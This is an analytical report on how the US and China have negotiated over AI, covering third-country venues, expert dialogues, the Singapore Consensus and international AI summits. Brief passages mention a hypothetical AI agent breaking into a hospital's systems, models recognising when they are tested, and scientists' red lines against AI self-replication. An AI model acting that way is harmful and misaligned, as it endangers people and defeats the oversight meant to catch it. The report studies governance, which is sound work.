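The same two governments often held their trade talks in third countries. Bessent and He Lifeng first met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, when new American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and China's on American goods 125%. Each government had been telling the public that the other had asked for talks, so a trip to either capital would have looked like a concession. Bessent said he was already going to Switzerland to negotiate with the Swiss, and that the Chinese team happened to be travelling in Europe. The delegations met at the residence of a Swiss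 ambassador, and each agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days.

In Geneva, the two sides also set up the consultation mechanism that later took up AI. Their joint statement allowed for further rounds in China, the United States or an agreed third country. In London in June, the delegations agreed how to carry out the Geneva deal, including Chinese exports of rare earths. In Stockholm in July they prepared an extension of the truce, and in Madrid in September they reached a framework on the ownership of TikTok's American business. In Kuala Lumpur in October they drafted terms that Trump and Xi approved in South Korea a few days later. Talks in Paris in March 2026 helped prepare for Trump's visit to Beijing.

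Saving face mattered most at the beginning, but convenience seems to have mattered more later. Madrid suited Bessent because he was on his way to Britain for Trump's state visit, and Trump was about to visit Kuala Lumpur for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders.

The hosts gained little that can be traced to hosting. Switzerland's president, Karin Keller-Sutter, used the Geneva weekend to discuss Swiss trade with Bessent. Less than three months later, Trump set a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, up from the 31% he had threatened in April. The Swiss got it down to 15% in November, after separate negotiations and promises of investment. In October, a month after the Madrid talks, Trump suggested expelling Spain from NATO and threatened it with tariffs over its low defence spending.

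Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on the day the Kuala Lumpur talks ended, but hosting may not explain it, since Cambodia signed one at the same summit without hosting any talks. Hosting can bring useful meetings and some prestige. Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, met both delegations in London, and in September 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry was still calling the truce the joint arrangement of the Kuala Lumpur consultation.

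The US and Chinese governments held talks in six cities in ten months, so no single host was hard to replace. A neutral location was probably important in May 2025, when neither side wanted to be seen visiting the other. By September 2026, China's He Lifeng could attend talks at a Manhattan bank without anyone seeing it as surrender.

### Looking for a broker

No account of the six meetings mentions Switzerland, Singapore or any other state carrying a message, suggesting wording or persuading a reluctant government to attend. China made one of the two main proposals, the pairing of Bessent and Liao Min, and the United States made the other, the notifications. The agreement in Washington came less than a week after Bessent publicly announced the idea of notifications.

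Secret diplomacy by a third country could still have escaped notice. Pakistan carried messages between Richard Nixon's White House and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, before Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, and very few people knew. But the United States and China had no embassies in each other's capitals then. A secret messenger would have had much less to do this time, because the two countries now have embassies, their trade negotiators meet regularly, and Trump and Xi had planned several meetings for 2026.

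US-China relations had improved by 2026, which probably explains both the choice of home venues and the progress on AI. The progress is therefore not evidence that meeting at home made the talks succeed. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no trade truce to build on and might have produced just as little in Washington.

Still, the record does not show that a third country was needed. A skilled mediator could have corrected the mistake made in Geneva, but in 2026 the two governments corrected it themselves. They gave the subject to senior economic officials who already knew each other, and they kept chip controls out of the proposal.

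Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so the dialogue has not softened the American policy that China most wanted to change in 2024. The accounts of the meetings also do not describe any developer changing a test or delaying a model because of the talks.

### What Bessent said about the American lead

In his television interview during the Beijing summit, Bessent linked the talks to America's lead in AI. He said that "the Chinese are substantially behind us" but have "a very advanced A.I. industry", and that the "two A.I. superpowers" would therefore start talking.

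He seems to reason that a government with the lead in AI can talk without appearing to beg for a slowdown, and can refuse any limit it dislikes. He also seems to think it has a reason to talk only if its rival is advanced enough for an accident or a stolen model to do serious harm.

Some evidence supports the first part. In *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race*, Singer recalls that the United States was at first relaxed about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of its lead. American officials became more competitive after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025. If Bessent is right, a narrower gap would make Washington less willing to talk.

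The Cold War suggests the opposite, since the strategic arms talks of 1969 began as the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. A country that is comfortably ahead has less reason to accept limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American lead may help explain why the agenda is so modest, since warnings about accidents and comparisons of testing methods don't require the United States to slow down.

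The second part of Bessent's argument is more discouraging for other countries. A country without a frontier lab has no powerful models whose accidents Washington needs to hear about, so it has no obvious claim to a seat at the talks. Trump said after the Beijing summit that other nations were involved in AI, "but mostly it is the two of us".

Singer expects other countries to join later. The Carnegie commentary argues that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, will have to be adopted worldwide, but the United States and China must lay the foundation first. An analyst quoted by Sedensky thought that other countries might follow the precedent of the notification mechanism. In both cases, smaller countries would join an arrangement after the two powers had designed it.

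### When a third country might still be needed

The strongest case for neutral venues is that US-China relations could get worse again. Putting AI into the trade mechanism gave the AI talks experienced negotiators and regular meetings, but a serious tariff dispute could now interrupt talks on both subjects. Switzerland was useful in May 2025 because the trade war was so bad. A government could keep a building and a few diplomats ready for another breakdown at little expense, and they might matter a lot if one happened.

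If calls on the incident channel go unanswered, a third country with good access in Beijing might be able to pass on a message. China-US Focus had already published doubts about an AI hotline in 2024, given the two countries' trouble with earlier crisis communications. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary.

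A third country might also help the two sides believe each other. Suppose that an AI agent built by a Chinese developer breaks into an American hospital's computers, and Beijing tells Washington that it was an accident. Washington would want proof. The developer's records might provide it, but they could also reveal how the model works, and American officials might suspect that someone had edited them. Experts from a third country could examine the records in confidence and report only whether they were consistent with an accident.

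Singer argues that the two governments should compare how they search for dangerous behaviour, but should not reveal how they try to get sensitive information out of a model. This suggests why a trusted examiner could be useful, since it could see material that neither rival would show the other. But neither government has offered such access, and the examiner would have to work quickly, because a president may have to respond to an attack the same night.

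Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva in 1963, and the main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The countries along the route helped keep the line working but had no say in what the superpowers sent over it.

The Chernobyl disaster is a more encouraging precedent for smaller countries. On 28 April 1986, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radiation that had not come from their reactors. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government publicly admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

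Sweden had its own detectors and was prepared to raise an awkward question, although no one had asked it to mediate. A smaller country could do something similar for AI if its experts could recognise a foreign model attacking computers on its territory and trace where it came from. It would then have information that both powers needed, whether or not they had invited it to their talks.

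## Unofficial and scientific meetings on neutral ground

During the long lapse in official talks on AI, private experts from the United States and China kept meeting, often in third countries. A smaller country can host such meetings more easily than official ones, but getting anything from these unofficial meetings into government policy is hard.

### How private talks can reach a government

Unofficial talks often begin by clarifying terms. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 noted that one Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security", while Americans use "AI security" mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Once each side knows what the other means, they can compare views of a risk and look for a sentence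 that everyone present will sign. Participants then brief their own governments, where officials may ignore the sentence or use it a year later when they need a result for a summit.

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) records a conversation between R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former American officials who take part in unofficial talks. Edelman says that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and rely on outsiders to do the thinking. He adds that governments have "total deniability" if an idea goes wrong. *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, calls this help a "diplomatic subsidy" and tells funders to ask how a dialogue's results would get into policy.

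A host's visas are important because Chinese scholars have had trouble getting into the United States. The experts in Beijing asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese chip and AI researchers to get conference visas. A Chinese institute may also find it easier to accept an invitation from a neutral government than from an American one. The host does not have to pay for the meetings. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for regular meetings in neutral countries between experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

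The process can fail if an expert has nobody in government to brief, if an election removes the official who was listening, or if the sentence is so general that a government can adopt it without changing anything.

### Singapore's conference of April 2025

In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On 26 April, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the conference, as saying that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Many of the scientists were already in Singapore that week for ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

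A committee of eight prepared a draft in advance. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua, two at the Montreal institute Mila and one in Singapore. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Participants then suggested changes in writing and in person. Song, Xue and colleagues published the result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in May 2025.

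The American contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese contributors came mainly from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. None came from Alibaba, ByteDance or Huawei. Everyone took part as an individual, so the Consensus did not bind their employers.

Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas:

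- Risk assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is. It includes setting thresholds at which a developer should act, and building secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model without anyone stealing it.
- Development means specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does.
- Control covers the period after release. Researchers would look for better ways to monitor systems, intervene when they misbehave and prepare society for disruption.

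Competitors could agree on this list partly because it requires little of them. The Consensus highlights "areas of mutual interest", in which a company loses little by sharing its results, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. Tegmark told Davies that the companies "don't have to share their secret sauce". The Consensus also leaves out policy research, so participants did not have to agree on what governments should require or what developers should do with the findings.

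### What the 2026 exchange added

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised a second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety at a hotel on Sentosa in May 2026, according to its *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. More than 100 people again contributed, this time from 13 countries.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area. It had been a subsection of control the year before, but a run of accidents and misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The new area includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of synthetic DNA orders and shared reporting of serious incidents. The update also gives more attention to tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested.

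A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, an operator should give an agent only the access its task needs and be able to interrupt it. The report draws on developers' practices and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Another addition regroups the research priorities by policy problem, such as cyberattacks or child safety, which should make them easier for officials to use.

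More Chinese companies took part in 2026. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Government bodies from Britain, South Korea, Japan and the EU contributed in both years, but no US federal agency is listed in either. American companies and academics could still brief the US government, but nobody in it had a stake in the text.

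Another country could have invited the scientists, many of whom already knew each other. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, all on the 2025 committee, had been meeting since 2023 in another series of US-China scientific dialogues. But Singapore provided civil servants to organise the meetings and help write the text, and it had good enough relations with both sides to attract American developers and, by the second year, large Chinese ones. Few other governments could have done the same, and none did in 2025.

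Singapore's motives are partly commercial. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) admitted that the country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and presented safety as part of its "value proposition" to companies and researchers.

### Has anyone acted on the priorities?

Teo also mentioned "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus prioritised, but did not name a funder or an amount. No government, foundation or lab appears to have publicly named a project it started because of the Consensus.

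Singapore has come closest. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), Teo described a $1 billion national AI research plan that includes work on responsible AI, but she did not present it as a response to the Consensus. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries try out a shared system for reporting AI incidents. The proposal matches one of the 2026 priorities, but it is also an obvious idea, and Wong said he modelled it on aviation. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that a month earlier another minister, Tan Kiat How, had called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting.

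Two American companies have made agreements with Singapore since the second exchange. Microsoft made the first in June, as CNA reported in *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). In October, Anthropic pledged technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models, according to Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026). Anthropic announced this while opening an office in Singapore, so it had business reasons to cooperate regardless of the Consensus.

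Influence would be hard to prove. The 2025 draft drew on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a lab that worked through every priority might be following its own plans. Showing influence would require finding a project that a lab had not planned before the meeting, or a budget that a funder increased after it.

A scientific conference also cannot give developers stronger incentives to prevent incidents, and these might be a bigger gap than research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

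### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the Lima understanding

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) started their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and members of both delegations wrote about military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions had shown the two sides "where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

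Participants also link the dialogue to the Lima understanding of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The evidence is mostly timing. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings reported that the two teams had agreed that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In January 2025, at an event about the dialogue, Brookings (2025) was "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed this principle. This implies, but does not quite claim, that the dialogue influenced the presidents, and it comes from an organisation that raises money for such talks.

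There are other explanations. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made the commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American arms-control official urged China and Russia to do the same. That month, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, proposed the subject for official talks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) attributes the result to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the governments.

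Washington clearly did not need a private dialogue to think of the principle. Beijing's decision needs explaining, because Lima was the first time China had made such a statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The Tsinghua centre, whose founding head, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, might have helped. Chinese officials may have found a formula less risky once their own experts had examined it for several years, though no published Chinese document confirms this. The dialogue may have made the understanding easier to reach, but the record does not show that it was necessary.

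The dialogue may have helped in Lima, but it had failed to prepare the two governments for their meeting in Geneva six months earlier. Brookings had described the private talks held since 2019 as partly a way to get the governments ready to deal with each other directly. Yet the official delegations arrived in Geneva with mismatched agendas, and Hass calls their meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. In the same month, experts from both countries met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes as a deeper exchange.

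There is clearer evidence that a separate US-China dialogue, on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches, moved closer to involving officials. After its second meeting, in 2025, the organisers agreed to draw up a joint workplan, and the American participants were invited to a track 1.5 arms-control forum in Changsha, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). But the forum was in China, and the organisers planned their own next meeting for Beijing, so private talks may need a neutral host less as they progress.

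### Scientists and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, mostly from China and the West. Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Later meetings took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

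Their statements are bolder than the Singapore Consensus. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, such as not copying or improving themselves without human approval and not helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their systems would stay within the red lines. In Shanghai they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

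The phrase has spread among experts. The American and Chinese participants at the October 2025 meeting in Beijing recommended that both governments promote "AI safety red lines" at the United Nations and elsewhere, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes defining them among its research priorities. Ideas seem to pass fairly easily between unofficial groups, perhaps because the groups share members. But neither government has adopted the scientists' list as a binding rule.

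Host governments had little to do with these meetings. The Berggruen Institute owned the Venice venue. Two of the four meetings were in China, so the scientists did not need neutral territory. Singapore contributed more by organising its own conference and continuing to hold it.

### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Supporters of such dialogues often mention the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in Nova Scotia, paid for the meeting and provided his house in the village. Soviet scientists attended even though Canada was a member of NATO.

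Six years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Pugwash had given scientists from both sides regular contact while their governments were negotiating. Some of these scientists had access to political leaders. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

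The best-documented Pugwash idea concerned underground nuclear tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", on each country's territory. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the detectors, so the treaty they signed left out underground tests and did not need the black boxes.

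Historians disagree about how much Pugwash mattered. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy. Sceptics give more weight to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, public anger about radioactive fallout and the official negotiations. Soviet scientists needed permission to attend, which makes it hard to tell whether a proposal was their own or one that Moscow wanted to test. If it came from Moscow, the conference was still useful for sending messages, though not as a source of ideas.

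The AI dialogues have a similar problem of evidence and a harder technical task. AI researchers cannot check whether a red line has been crossed as reliably as physicists could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which is one reason the Singapore Consensus gives so much space to measurement.

### Agreement among people who cannot commit anyone

Edelman accepts that participants in track 2 talks do not speak for their governments, and regards this as the advantage of such talks. Participants can explore a compromise that an official could not mention without appearing to offer it, and governments can then adopt part of it or reject it. Sceptics object that participants agree because none of them has to carry out what they sign.

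This answers the objection better for the Chinese participants than for the Americans. A scholar at a Chinese state university probably won't sign a text that Beijing strongly opposes, so the signature gives Washington a rough idea of what Beijing might accept. An American academic can sign almost anything without consulting the White House, so Beijing learns less from an American signature.

Another weakness is that unofficial groups make so many recommendations that some will match later policy by chance. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, a Tsinghua expert called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. But the October 2025 group had also recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, and that Britain, Canada and Singapore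 join discussions of extreme AI risks. Washington and Beijing announced no such pledge at their 2026 summits, and they kept the new dialogue bilateral.

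## Hosting AI summits and United Nations conferences

Ministers, unlike scholars at a private dialogue, can commit their governments. Since 2023, Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an AI summit for ministers and company heads, and Switzerland will host the next one in June 2027. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have held conferences on military AI, and the United Nations opened its own talks in Geneva in July 2026.

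A host picks the theme and dates, decides whom to invite and writes the first draft of whatever the governments will sign. It chooses which subjects go in the main sessions and which go to side events, and it can propose a deadline or a new body to continue the work afterwards. AI summits leave more of this to the host than most diplomatic meetings do, because they have no treaty or permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat have limited the series' long-term effect on policy.

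The host cannot control whether the United States and China sign or whether companies keep their promises.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain kept the first AI summit small and its theme narrow. About 100 people met at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China although members of his own party objected. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

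The next day Britain brought together a smaller group without China, and its members agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The declaration itself contained no tests and no specific requests of companies.

The summit's longest-lasting result is the International AI Safety Report, which Singapore's scientists later drew on. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, traces the report to Bletchley's aim of a shared understanding of the dangers. Yoshua Bengio led the writing, and the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February. It gives governments with few AI experts a common account of the evidence for free. But the United States, previously an important supporter, did not back the report, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

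### What the companies promised in Seoul

South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-host, and the two governments asked companies as well as states for promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China signed later.

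Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release. It would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The law firm Freshfields noted that the companies also agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

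A company that keeps this promise writes a set of if-then rules. One rule might be that if tests show a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will withhold it until safeguards block such help. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and judge its own results, and they set no penalty for breaking them. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

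Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the EU signed a ministerial statement on AI safety. China took part but did not sign. Zhipu therefore accepted more specific duties in Seoul than its own government did.

### What the companies did afterwards

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. South Korea, the host, had therefore got a full framework from only one of its two signatories. The deadline for publishing was a summit hosted by France, yet Mistral, the leading French developer, did not meet it.

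Three of the 12 companies published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it cannot explain all of them. Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit opened, perhaps with the summit in mind. The other nine published afterwards, and the timing suggests that the deadline influenced several of them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all released frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit, although xAI's was a draft.

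The frameworks are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

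All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often defined thresholds with words like "severe", which they can interpret as they like, and most wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. Some measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

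These scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved. A company might test its models carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own rules, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

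Lawmakers have built on the frameworks, though the Seoul text did not require them to. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks to its AI Office. It was easier to make frameworks compulsory once a dozen companies had shown that they could write one, though legislators might have copied the early Anthropic and OpenAI documents without any summit.

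The Seoul AI summit is the best evidence that a host without a frontier lab can change what companies do. The change was modest, because most of the nine companies published documents that commit them to little, and the company with the highest-scoring framework already had one before the summit. It also depended on asking a few companies for something specific by a set date.

### Paris and New Delhi

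France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, culture, energy use and AI for the public good. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a turn from caution to "boosterism". China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. France would have found it hard to write a draft that satisfied both governments.

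The Paris summit's most concrete product was Current AI, a foundation that supports public-interest AI projects. It started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and, unlike earlier hosts, opened it to people without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts the recorded attendance at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. The programme had seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, ranging from science to human capital. Chatham House warned during the summit that an event with so many agendas would not produce a meaningful agreement on international rules.

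Even the choice of dates affected who came. The summit coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that this kept important people away. China sent a smaller and quieter delegation than it had to Paris, and *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, suggests the New Year holiday as one reason.

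The United States at first seemed likely to refuse again to sign the summit's declaration. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The same day India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already a huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsements, according to Common Dreams. The next day India published a list of 88 endorsers that included both the United States and China, ThePrint reported. The list comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three more countries soon joined.

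Kratsios had not changed his mind. The New Delhi Declaration consists largely of aspirations borrowed from earlier UN resolutions, according to IAPS, and does not mention frontier AI. A host can usually get signatures by removing whatever a government might refuse, but the signatures then mean very little.

India's agreement with the companies was also milder than South Korea's. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve how they test models in more languages and settings. The agreement could help countries whose languages developers test poorly, and it is probably the summit's most useful result. But it contains no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

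### Conferences on military AI

The Netherlands began a separate series of conferences on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short call for responsible use. South Korea hosted the second conference in September 2024 and offered a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". About 60 governments endorsed it, but China attended and did not. At the third conference, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves while rivals move ahead.

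The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that they had sponsored, so the discussion no longer depends on a country offering to host the next conference.

The two series together produced seven texts for governments to sign.

| Place and date | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
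| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI safety | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
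| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI for growth and social good | Signed | Signed |

The Biden administration signed all four texts that hosts put to it, and the Trump administration has signed only the least substantive of three. The change of president explains the American record better than anything the hosts did. China's record is harder to explain, because it twice refused to sign in Seoul but signed in Britain and the Netherlands, and all three host countries are American allies.

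Governments sometimes accept elsewhere what they refuse at a conference. Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States joined the Spanish text, but after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The conferences may have made such ideas familiar, but the two governments seem to prefer agreeing on them in private.

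### The United Nations in Geneva

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes the two as interlinked. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue.

The United States opposed the project early and was the only country to push back when speakers at the UN welcomed the new Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN created both bodies despite American opposition, which might have stopped them if the UN had needed a consensus.

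The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, although neither has much weight in the AI industry. A UN chair has less freedom than a summit host, because every member state may attend and the Assembly has already set the mandate. But the chairs decide how to record what governments said. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil-society project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. El Salvador's representative said that many states had been "eager to finally have a say in artificial intelligence governance", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

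The Dialogue ended with a summary by its chairs, which covered topics such as child protection and the gap in computing power between rich and poor countries. No government had to sign it, so none could embarrass the hosts by refusing, but none took on any duties either. The companies that would have to change their conduct also had little representation. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) notes that the leaders of the American frontier labs stayed away from the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva that week.

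*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior official at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, considers binding global rules essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Days earlier, the scientific panel had warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it was too late to act on it.

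Technical standards may matter more. At the same summit, the ITU hosted the launch of a project to build a testing system around its standard for comparing general-purpose AI models. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that work. Even a country that hosts no meetings could affect how companies measure safety by sending competent engineers to the committees that write such standards.

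### Rival gatherings in the summer of 2026

A neutral host is more valuable when the United States and China have nowhere else to make their case, but in 2026 both had plenty of other venues. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses the UN Dialogue alongside the G7 summit at Évian in France and China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The G7 includes the United States and its closest rich allies but excludes China, which was building its own institutions in Shanghai.

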